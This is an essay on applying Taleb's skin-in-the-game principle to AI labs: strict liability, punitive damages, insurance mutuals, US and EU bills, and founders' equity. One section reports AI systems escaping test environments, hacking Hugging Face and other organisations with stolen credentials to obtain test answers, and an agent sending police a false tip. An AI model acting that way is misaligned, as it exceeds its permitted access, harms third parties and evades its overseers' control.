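# Taleb's Skin in the Game and the Accountability of AI Labs

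## What does Taleb mean by skin in the game?

In everyday English, a person with skin in the game has a personal stake in a venture's outcome. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, gave the phrase a stricter meaning in *Skin in the Game* (2018). He argues that people whose decisions can hurt others should bear a share of the harm when those decisions go wrong. Taleb thinks that fairness requires this, and that no system manages risk well without it. Many of his examples come from finance, but critics now make a similar demand of AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

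Taleb's idea of skin in the game requires exposure to harm. He therefore excludes bonuses and share options, though ordinary usage would include them because they give their holders a stake in success. A share option pays when the price rises and expires worthless when the price falls, so an executive who receives one for free can gain a lot and lose nothing. This is an asymmetric payoff, in which a decision-maker's possible gain and possible loss differ greatly in size. It creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the losses.

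Economists have studied moral hazard for decades, but Taleb and the philosopher Constantine Sandis complain in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) that economists neglected cases where the losses are also rare and hard to foresee. Their subject is tail risk, the risk of a rare event that does very large harm. Arnold Kling, who reviewed *Skin in the Game* for Econlib, picks out an example that shows the difference between ordinary risk and tail risk. The number of Americans who drown in their bathtubs will practically never double from one year to the next, while the number killed by terrorists easily could. A few calm years are therefore weak evidence of safety from terrorism and similar risks.

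### Taleb's main cases

The oldest case is in the code of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, from some 3,800 years ago. If a house collapsed and killed its owner, its builder was to be put to death. Taleb and Sandis call this "the best risk-management rule ever", less for the revenge than because a builder knows more about the risks he hides than anyone who has to find them. A builder who wants to cut corners will do it in the foundations, where the client cannot see and an inspector may not look. The threat of death gives him a reason to avoid dangers that only he would know about.

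Taleb does not want the penalty applied literally. He cites the Babylonian Talmud, which reads "eye for eye" figuratively because, under a literal reading, a blind man who blinded others would owe them nothing. Money can replace the eye or the life if the sum is painful enough to deter.

Drivers don't need such a code, because dangerous driving puts them at risk even without legislation. In a talk at Google, also titled *Skin in the Game*, Taleb pointed out that a person driving against traffic at 150 miles an hour could kill a great many people, yet we hardly ever hear of this happening, because such drivers are among the first to die.

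Bankers don't automatically have skin in the game, so somebody would have to impose it. According to *Skin in the Game* (Penguin, 2019), Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, collected more than $120 million from Citibank in the decade before the 2008 crash. Taxpayers then rescued the bank, and Rubin paid nothing back. Taleb calls this the "Bob Rubin trade". He objects that Rubin kept his gains while strangers covered the losses, and that Rubin then blamed an event he said nobody could have foreseen.

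Taleb and Sandis make the same complaint about corporate managers in general. They write that between 2000 and 2010, investors in the US stock market lost up to two trillion dollars compared with holding cash or Treasury bills, while managers received more than four hundred billion dollars in compensation. They admit that the first figure depends on how it is measured. A falling market does not prove that managers were hiding risks, but the comparison does show that managers can do well while owners do badly.

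### What exposure is supposed to achieve

Taleb values skin in the game more for removing people who take bad risks than for deterring them. In the Penguin edition, he insists that it is "more filter than deterrence". Bad pilots crash, and forecasters who bet their own money badly go broke. Those who remain are safer on average, even if none of them has learned anything. Skin in the game also deters, since a banker who would have to repay losses has a reason not to hide a risk until after the bonus is paid.

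Taleb and Sandis match the two effects to two kinds of culprit. Crooks know they are hiding a risk, so the prospect of loss restrains them fairly soon. Fools don't know, so the prospect can't deter them, and only an actual bankruptcy removes them from the business. This second effect is slow, and fools can harm others before it works. When an incompetent pilot crashes, as Taleb told his audience at Google, the passengers die too. The filter protects only people on later flights.

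Fairness is a reason to expose people to the consequences of their own decisions, even if doing so wouldn't change their behaviour. Taleb appeals to the silver rule: do not do to others what you would not want them to do to you. Someone who gambles at other people's expense, and accepts responsibility only if the gamble succeeds, breaks that rule whether or not anyone gets hurt. Taleb and Sandis use an example from philosophy in which two drivers are equally reckless but only one kills a pedestrian. They hold that both drivers did equal wrong because both imposed the same risk. They add that a person can't justify thousands of dangerous actions by pointing out that each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in tragedy.

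Taleb also claims that exposure teaches people what is true, because those who suffer from their mistakes find out which of their beliefs are false, while others can keep believing them. This is the most contestable part of his case. Speaking at Google, he contrasted plumbers, whose customers judge them, with restaurants that win prizes from journalists and other restaurateurs. He said most of the prize-winners had since closed. For the same reason, he accepts dentists as experts but rejects epidemiologists, who in his view get no feedback from reality. This evidence is thin. The restaurant story came from a friend who had invested in the business, and plenty of restaurants without prizes also close. Epidemiologists do see their forecasts fail, even if the failures do them little harm. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that false beliefs last longer when they don't harm the people who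 hold them.

### The arithmetic of one-sided pay

Taleb and Sandis put the core of the argument into a formula. Picture an agent, such as a fund manager, who acts for a principal, such as the fund's investors. In every period the venture ends either above some hurdle, which can simply be zero, or below it. After a good period the agent collects a fixed share of the gain. After a bad one the agent collects nothing and the job ends. If the periods are independent of one another and the horizon is long, the agent's expected pay is about

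γ · E⁺ · F⁺ / (1 − F⁺)

Gamma (γ) is the agent's share of the gains, between 0 and 1. E⁺ is the average gain in a good period, and F⁺ is the probability that a period is good. The agent can expect F⁺ / (1 − F⁺) good periods before the first bad one. If 99 periods in 100 are good, that number is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99.

The agent's expected pay depends on how often losses happen, since their probability is 1 − F⁺, but not on how large they are. A bad period's only effect on the agent is to end the pay, whether the loss is 20 or 2,000. The principal bears the difference. The principal's expected result in each period is F⁺ · E⁺ plus F⁻ · E⁻, where F⁻ is the probability of a bad period and E⁻ is its average (negative) result. An agent can therefore raise the expected pay and lower the principal's expected result at the same time by choosing ventures that fail less often but lose much more when they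 do.

Suppose a project gains 10 with probability 99% and loses 2,000 with probability 1%. Its expected value is 9.9 − 20, or −10.1, and nobody should take it on with their own money. An agent who receives 10% of the gains and bears none of the losses expects to gain 0.99 and will want to go ahead. If the same agent also bears 10% of the losses, they expect 0.99 − 2, or −1.01, and have the same reason to refuse as the owner.

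The gap widens over the life of the arrangement. By the formula, an agent who bears no losses expects to earn 0.1 × 10 × 99 = 99 in total, while the project's expected loss is about 1,010. The agent would still expect 99 if the rare loss were 20,000 instead of 2,000. A sound project that gains 10 with probability 80% and loses 10 with probability 20% is worth +6 a round to its owner, but the agent expects only 4 from it in total because the first loss comes so soon. The agent would therefore always choose the ruinous project over the sound one.

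In this example, bearing anything above about 5% of the losses would change the agent's mind. But the agent must be able to pay. Ten percent of the loss is 200, and the agent will have earned only 99 from 99 good rounds.

Success makes matters worse, since principals tend to entrust more money to people with a good record. Taleb and Sandis calculate that, with a 90% chance of success per period over a limited run of periods, the multiplier on the agent's pay is about 5.5 if the stake stays constant and about 446 if it grows with each good period at a continuous rate of 0.3. Their example is IndyMac, an American lender whose risks kept growing in the absence of losses until it failed in the subprime crisis. A careful look at the record would not have given much warning. For example, in one heavily skewed distribution they describe, more than 90% of outcomes are better than the true average.

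### What Taleb and Sandis concede

Taleb and Sandis call the rule necessary but "perhaps not sufficient", and they give one reason in a footnote. They cite research by Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, which found overconfident chief executives who invested a disproportionate amount in their own companies. Taleb and Sandis accept that such people may take more risk because their own money is at stake, but answer that executives who understand risk poorly are also more likely to ruin themselves. This is the filter again, and it doesn't protect people who are hurt before the executives are ruined.

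Reputation counts as exposure in their account. A surgeon whose mistakes are visible, for example, loses future earnings. Reputation stops working as a penalty when the gains outweigh its loss, when the person responsible can shift the blame, or when the harm appears so late or so far away that nobody traces it back to them.

They also concede that exposure is sometimes impossible to enforce. In those cases they advise changing the system so that errors do less damage, mostly by making institutions smaller and more local. For systemic risks they go further and say that some people should not make certain decisions at all, which is close to Taleb's separate argument that no gain justifies a risk of ruin.

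Taleb also has doubts about company founders, although he generally admires entrepreneurs. Eliason's *Skin in the Game*, a page of excerpts from the book, includes a passage in which Taleb writes that many founders who rely on venture capital lack true skin in the game, because they aim to sell the company or float it on the stock market. So owning a large stake is not enough for him if the owner plans to sell it before the risks materialize. He thinks better of hedge fund managers, who he says keep at least half of their net worth in their own funds.

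### Lawsuits before regulation

Bankers and builders will not usually accept losses voluntarily, so someone has to impose them. Taleb and Sandis would like to do this without the state where possible. For example, customers can refuse to buy from a cook who does not eat his own food. This works between people who deal with each other, but it does not protect a bystander who never agreed to the deal.

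Taleb describes two ways to protect citizens from powerful corporations, in a passage David Gordon quotes in *Global Elites Have No Skin in the Game*, his review of the book for The Austrian. One is regulation, which Taleb thinks restricts freedom and hands power to officials and their cronies. He prefers the other, which is to restore exposure "in the form of legal liability, and the possibility of an efficient lawsuit", and he praises the common law of the English-speaking countries for having grown by trial and error. But he allows for some regulation "if you can't effectively sue", according to the Kirkus review of the book.

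He also warns that people will game tort law, under which victims sue for harm. He gives the example of a doctor treating a mildly ill patient. If the doctor doesn't prescribe the approved drug and the patient dies within weeks, the family can sue. If the doctor prescribes the drug and it does damage decades later, nobody will connect the damage to the drug. Legal liability therefore pushes the doctor towards the treatment with the slow, hidden risk, and it can't correct the asymmetric payoff unless it also covers that later harm.

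### Taleb on AI

Taleb's own remarks about AI do not address the accountability of the labs. At Google he said in passing that machine learning succeeds because it "has no ideas" and learns from the inside, much like a trader who makes money in a commodity he could not describe correctly. InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026) reported that in an October 2026 interview with Bloomberg Television he called people buying AI shares naive, because the pioneers of a technology seldom collect its profits. He recalled that Apple had practically founded the personal computer market and later came close to bankruptcy. The warning concerns shareholders' own money and leaves open who should pay when an AI system injures someone else.

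Other writers have applied the argument to AI labs. Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, described AI as another case of a few players capturing enormous gains while "outsourcing the downside risks/harms to the broader public", which is the arrangement Taleb calls the Bob Rubin trade. A month later Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, demanded that AI executives who knowingly endanger the public face personal legal consequences, in addition to any penalty for their companies.

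## Can legal liability make AI companies pay for the harm they cause?

Taleb prefers lawsuits to regulation for making companies pay for the harm they cause, and people have begun to sue AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that seven families filed lawsuits in November 2025 alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide among their users.

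In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had harmed a third party. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability*, reported that the system escaped its test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and took the answers to a test of hacking skill. According to Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, OpenAI didn't realise for nearly a week that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

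Other labs reported similar incidents. Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and Meta said a model had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration and hacked another company. In October Anthropic revealed that one of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the authorities learned of this only months later. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately.

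The known damage was small. It was also unclear who would have had to pay if it had been large.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company is legally responsible for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it is responsible even if it was careful. A tiger served as the example for both rules in the autumn of 2026. Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that an owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does. That owner has been negligent. In Kahn's example, the owner took precautions but in many jurisdictions must still pay anyone the tiger hurts, which is strict liability.

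In theory, strict liability and negligence can lead a company to spend the same amount on safety. Suppose a lab runs a 2% risk of an accident that would cost other people $10 billion, and could halve the risk by spending $50 million. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it cuts the lab's expected liability from $200 million to $100 million, so the lab will take it. Under negligence, the lab will also take it, because a court that made the same calculation would find the lab careless for skipping it.

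In practice, courts compare a company's conduct with the best practices of its industry, as Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. They seldom weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. If no other lab takes the $50 million precaution, a lab that skips it will probably not be negligent. The lab saves $50 million, and the public bears the extra $100 million of expected harm. Strict liability would still give the lab a reason to pay for the precaution and to look for safeguards that nobody has invented. The lab would also have a reason to run fewer dangerous experiments, since even careful ones leave some risk.

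Strict liability also fits Taleb's point that a builder knows more than anyone else about the risks he hides, because the victim does not have to find out how the company was careless. The main drawback is that useful products may arrive later or not at all. A lab would pay for all the harm its models do but collect only part of the benefit, since much of it goes to customers and the public.

### The law in the United States and Europe

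In the US, most claims against AI developers would fall under state tort law, usually as negligence claims. States also hold manufacturers strictly liable for some defective products, but courts disagree about whether software is a product, and the test for defective design often resembles the one for negligence. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both support civil cases. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also warned that criminal hacking laws may not cover these cases, because prosecutors often have to prove intent.

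Porcaro argues that strict liability is already available. American courts apply it to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting, which remain seriously dangerous however careful people are, and he thinks advanced AI qualifies because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. A court might disagree, because the doctrine traditionally concerns physical harm from uncommon activities, and stealing test answers does no physical harm. The case for strict liability would be much stronger if an AI agent shut down a hospital.

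The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes without any proof of fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

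The directive has gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property or data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. In most cases a maker can also avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which may often be true of a new model's behaviour. Claims generally expire after ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, so Taleb's worry about the drug that does its damage decades later still applies. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

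*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German court ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Even strict liability fails if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed solving this by combining strict liability with punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's actual loss. Courts normally award punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct, but Weil would use them after near-catastrophes to charge the company for the much larger disaster it had risked.

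Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. The other $9 billion falls on the public, and the firm has no financial reason to spend anything to prevent it.

Now suppose the same weakness has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that the firm would survive. If a court then adds $90 billion to the ordinary damages, the firm's expected loss rises by 10% of $90 billion, which is the missing $9 billion. In general,

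extra damages = (probability of catastrophe × harm the firm could not pay) / probability of the smaller accident

The method works only if the smaller accident comes first and is fairly likely. If the catastrophe comes first, no court will have had the chance to impose the extra damages. If the smaller accident's probability were 1% instead of 10%, those damages would have to be $900 billion, nearly everything the firm owns. Below 0.9%, they would exceed the firm's value, and the method would fail.

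The smaller accident and the catastrophe must also share a cause. Otherwise, a firm could avoid the punitive damages by preventing only the smaller accident, leaving the public as exposed to the catastrophe as before. The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is to identify a shared cause. It did little damage and exposed a failure of containment, but experts could argue for years about which larger disaster it made more likely.

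A court would then have to estimate the risk of that disaster, with no record of past catastrophes to rely on. In the example, the extra damages would be $900 billion if the court put the risk at 1% instead of 0.1%, and $9 billion if it put the risk at 0.01%. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes getting estimates ahead of time. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same done for the most severe AI risks. Those estimates would give courts a starting point, though they would still depend heavily on the assumptions.

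American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Under that guideline, $90 billion of punitive damages would normally require an accident that caused about $10 billion of harm, but Weil's method would be most useful after accidents that caused far less.

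### Making sure that someone can pay

A company is judgment-proof when the damages a court would award exceed its assets and insurance. Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, examined whether the leading developers could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Based on 2025 figures, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors to put in more money.

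*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares AI risks with disasters that cost far more than $20 billion. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the US $16 trillion by one estimate. All the property and casualty insurers in the US together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion.

Trout's first remedy, proposed in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), comes from nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would carry limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophic accidents, with compulsory insurance. Exclusive liability means that victims claim from the developer alone, even if a supplier or customer was partly to blame, which avoids long disputes over who should pay. Limiting how much the developer can owe makes the risk easier to insure.

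The liability cap is hard to reconcile with Taleb's principle, because the public still bears the risk of the most extreme losses. Trout responds in his 2025 paper that a high enough cap would do little harm, since developers probably wouldn't take much more care if their liability were higher.

Compulsory insurance makes a judgment-proof company pay before an accident happens. The company could never cover the full loss, but it can pay a yearly premium that reflects the risk, and it can lower the premium by becoming safer. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has little reason to insure against bills it would never pay. Trout cites research by the economist Judson Boomhower, who found that when Texas introduced an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers, small producers did less environmental damage and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

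#### When insurance makes things safer

Insurance can also bring back the moral hazard that liability was meant to remove, because the insurer pays for the accident. Trout therefore asks when insurers prevent more harm than they encourage. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hit bystanders, who, unlike customers, cannot influence a company by abandoning its product.

His best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and charges each plant according to what the inspectors find. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, also have a good record, because members pay for each other's accidents and so have a reason to watch one another. Public compensation funds such as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund are at the other extreme. Oil companies pay into it at a fixed rate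 per barrel, so being careful doesn't lower a company's contribution.

A badly designed insurance mandate would do little good. Trout imagines one that requires about $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI harm and lets insurers choose what to exclude. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would instead require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from an outside insurer with a high financial rating. Insurers probably wouldn't voluntarily provide much more than $500 million, so he thinks the government should encourage the labs to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry cover them if the labs don't.

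Two billion dollars is 0.02% of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example, so the scheme would hardly compensate the victims. It would be useful for the inspections and for making risky conduct more expensive. Both work only if insurers can tell a safe lab from a dangerous one. Trout admits that this will be hard and that insurers may have to base premiums on crude measures such as a company's size. A lab would then get no discount for being more careful, though it might pay less if it did less.

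Trout notes that under a negligence rule, an insurer with a monopoly can save money by keeping the industry's standards low, because a company that meets them is not negligent. A mutual insurer owned by the leading labs would be especially tempted to do this, since its owners set the standards. Strict liability removes that temptation, which is a good reason to settle the liability rule before creating the mutual.

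In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, published on the website Lawfare in September 2026, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani argued for a mutual insurer for AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, fund shared safety research and have members review each other's incidents. They think existing liability falls short because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers instead of expert investigations. They model the mutual on a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, that insurer encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. But house fires are frequent enough for an insurer to learn from them, while AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare for that.

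Ordinary insurance has offered little help so far. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), a RAND study of insurance filings found that most insurers do not say whether their policies cover AI losses. Some insurers have begun to exclude such losses outright.

#### Sending the bill to competitors

Friedman proposes that if a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other leading companies would have to cover the remaining damages, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula could estimate riskiness from the computing power a company uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. American nuclear operators already have a similar obligation. If an accident anywhere in the country exhausts the insurance of the operator that had it, each operator must contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor.

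Friedman hopes that companies with so much to lose from a competitor's mistake would watch each other and share safety tools. To limit moral hazard, he would normally make the company that caused the harm spend everything it had before the others paid. He adds that the moral hazard already exists, because the public pays for whatever a bankrupt company can't. His plan would move that cost to companies that understand the technology and might be able to stop a reckless competitor.

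It is doubtful how much labs could see of each other's work, since they guard their training methods closely and OpenAI took days to notice what its own system had done. The labs also might not have enough money to cover the harm. In the earlier example, adding four competitors worth $1 trillion each would raise the most victims could collect from $1 trillion to $5 trillion, half of the harm. The plan also departs from Taleb's principle, since a careful lab would pay for decisions it did not make.

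### The debate of autumn 2026

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, led the calls for liability in Congress. On 17 September he complained that AI executives were warning of the end of the world while asking for an exemption from antitrust law. He proposed instead to "make them liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do". *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that two weeks later Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill under which the developers and operators of AI agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking.

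The bill is milder than Hawley's remark. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This is close to a negligence standard, and courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable in an industry with few settled standards. The bill is also limited to hacking. Even so, most Republicans at the September hearing were cautious and stressed the need to keep up with China.

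On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm done by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In June, she had worked with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, on a draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. General tort law doesn't target AI and might survive such a ban, but a state law imposing strict liability on AI developers might not.

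Another proposal, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would reduce liability. It would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes their tools make when professionals such as doctors use them, provided that the developers publish certain information about their models. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse.

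Some opponents of regulation also favour liability. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees with Hawley that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. But he objects to investors such as Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks who, he says, use liability as an argument against regulation. He argues that aviation has both and needs both to be safe.

Marcus and Hawley argued about this in the Senate in 2023. Hawley, who thought regulators tend to end up serving the companies they oversee, asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue. Marcus said that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing laws have gaps. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for a hundred billion dollars.

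Hawley is right that a company can respond to the threat of liability long before any verdict, but the threat is weak if nobody knows which rule a court will apply. If a ruling on the Hugging Face break-in took a decade, the systems involved would be obsolete by then. Taleb himself accepts some regulation where people can't sue effectively.

Kahn reports that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last is plausible because a lab that had to pay for its customers' accidents might prefer to do the work itself, so that it could control the risk and keep the profit.

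Liability would create the most difficulty for open-source developers. They publish models for anyone to download and change, so they can't recall a dangerous copy or see what people do with it. A large company might stop publishing models if it had to pay for every misuse, but a volunteer with no assets could carry on because they would have nothing to pay damages with. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which protects volunteers but leaves anyone their software harms without a strict liability claim against them.

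## What do the people who run AI labs personally stand to lose?

A court can bankrupt an AI company without touching the homes or savings of the people who ran it. Shareholders have limited liability, so their shares can become worthless, but they don't owe the company's unpaid debts. Most of the executives still have a fortune in shares to lose. The law could also punish them personally, and they would die in an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

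### Fortunes that can only fall to zero

Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Its seven co-founders hold between 232 and 244 million shares each, according to calculations from the company's filing in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each stake is worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged to give most of this wealth away, but they have sold very little so far. Existing shareholders sold a total of 23.6 million shares in the offering, while the founders together hold 1.69 billion.

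The salaries of Anthropic's founders are small compared with their stakes in the company. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each earn $1.4 million a year. A founder's stake is worth about 14,000 times that amount.

Elon Musk's share award at SpaceX, which owns the lab SpaceXAI, is closer to a free option. Gerut reports that before going public in June 2026, SpaceX awarded him 1.3 billion shares that he receives only if the company reaches certain targets, including a human colony on Mars. The awards could be worth $650 billion or more. If the company misses the targets, he loses the awards but keeps all the shares he already had. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta receive shares in parent companies that still earn most of their revenue from advertising,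 so the researchers' wealth depends less on AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the exception. Dina (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* that he owns no shares in the company directly and has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment. Altman now calls this a mistake because it made people trust him less. When an interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true", and he spoke of having the most interesting job in the world and leaving a mark. Someone with those motives can gain a great deal from taking risks even without owning shares.

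Shares expose their owners to loss, but only up to the value of the shares. Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion is about to release a model that has a 98% chance of adding $100 billion to the lab's value and a 2% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. If the harm happens, the victims take everything the lab has and are still $8.5 trillion short. The lab's expected gain is $98 billion minus $30 billion, or $68 billion, so the expected gain of a founder with 1.4% of the shares is almost $1 billion. The expected harm is $200 billion, of which the lab would pay $30 billion. The founder's expected gain would be the same if the possible harm were $100 trillion.

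Unlike the fund manager in Taleb and Sandis's formula, a founder loses money when a venture fails, and so has a good reason to protect the company. But that stake gives the founder no extra reason to avoid a disaster larger than one that would destroy the company.

### Shares and the people who raise the alarm

Equity can also punish the wrong behaviour, by making staff risk more when they warn the public about a danger than when they help create it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and dropped the terms. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

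Risk evaluators, the employees who judge whether a new model is safe to release, face a milder form of this conflict without any such clause. Labs pay their staff largely in shares, whose price would probably fall if the company had to hold back a model. An evaluator who owns $3 million of shares and thinks a delay would cut their price by a fifth would expect to lose $600,000 by recommending one. The lab could remove the conflict by paying evaluators in cash.

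Letting evaluators keep their shares could make their objections more persuasive. An objection that costs the evaluator $600,000 is a costly signal, an action that is credible because it would be too expensive for someone insincere. Management might dismiss the same objection from an evaluator with nothing to lose. Evaluators with ordinary contracts may also seem more like colleagues than inspectors, and other employees may be more willing to accept an expensive decision from a colleague.

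But the signal is useful only if management would otherwise ignore the warning. If a lab had decided in advance which test results would stop a release, and kept to that, it wouldn't need to know what the warning had cost anyone. Labs may not keep to such rules, so the signal has some value. But paying evaluators in shares also makes warnings rarer. An unsure evaluator with $600,000 at stake has a reason to decide that the model is probably fine, perhaps without noticing the bias, and nobody else can tell the resulting silence from an honest all-clear. Paying evaluators in cash therefore seems better, though it doesn't change the incentives of the executives who receive their advice and own far more shares.

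### What happened at banks

Economists have studied whether bankers with more of their own money at stake run safer banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, measured how much the chief executive of each of 95 American banks stood to gain at the end of 2006 from a 1% rise in the bank's share price. They then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, adjusting for differences such as size.

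Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. An increase of one standard deviation in the chief executive's stake was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. The pattern remained when they left out the investment banks, so the collapses of Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns don't explain it. Cash bonuses and share options, which Taleb would blame first, did not predict worse results after Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for other differences between the banks.

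These are correlations, so they don't show that large shareholdings caused the losses, but there is no sign that the shareholdings prevented them. The economists also found no significant link with share returns when they measured the chief executive's stake as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars.

More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported selling no shares during the crisis. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares and the median $5.1 million, although many had taken out large sums in earlier years. In Taleb and Sandis's terms, these executives look more like fools than crooks, since people who knew what was coming would have sold.

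Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied personal liability, which puts more at risk than owning shares does. Bankers in nineteenth-century New England could have to pay from their own pockets when their banks failed. Their creditors could also pursue much of their wives' property until the states passed laws protecting it. These laws reduced the liability of bankers who married afterwards, but not of those already married. The economists could therefore compare bankers in the same region and period who had different amounts to lose.

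Between 1867 and 1880, the banks run by the protected husbands borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Koudijs and colleagues found the largest effects among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which makes it less likely that newly married bankers were bolder for other reasons, such as their age.

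The two studies are compatible because owning shares and being liable for losses can push a banker in opposite directions. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and owes its depositors $90 million, which leaves $10 million for the shareholders. The bank considers a gamble with a 60% chance of gaining $10 million and a 40% chance of losing $30 million. On average, the gamble loses $6 million. But the shareholders can't lose more than their $10 million, and the depositors bear the other $20 million. The shareholders therefore gain $2 million on average, which is $6 million in expected gains minus $4 million in expected losses.

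A manager who owns half the shares expects to gain $1 million from the gamble, and one who owns a tenth expects only $200,000, so giving a manager more shares makes the gamble more tempting. If the manager with half the shares must also repay half of what the depositors lose, the bad outcome costs that manager $15 million instead of $5 million, and the manager's expected gain of $1 million becomes an expected loss of $3 million.

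In an AI lab, the public is in the depositors' position. A founder with $20 billion in one company may well be more cautious than these sums imply, since few people would bet their whole fortune on slightly favourable odds. Even so, the New England evidence supports making executives answer for harm to outsiders more than it supports giving them more shares.

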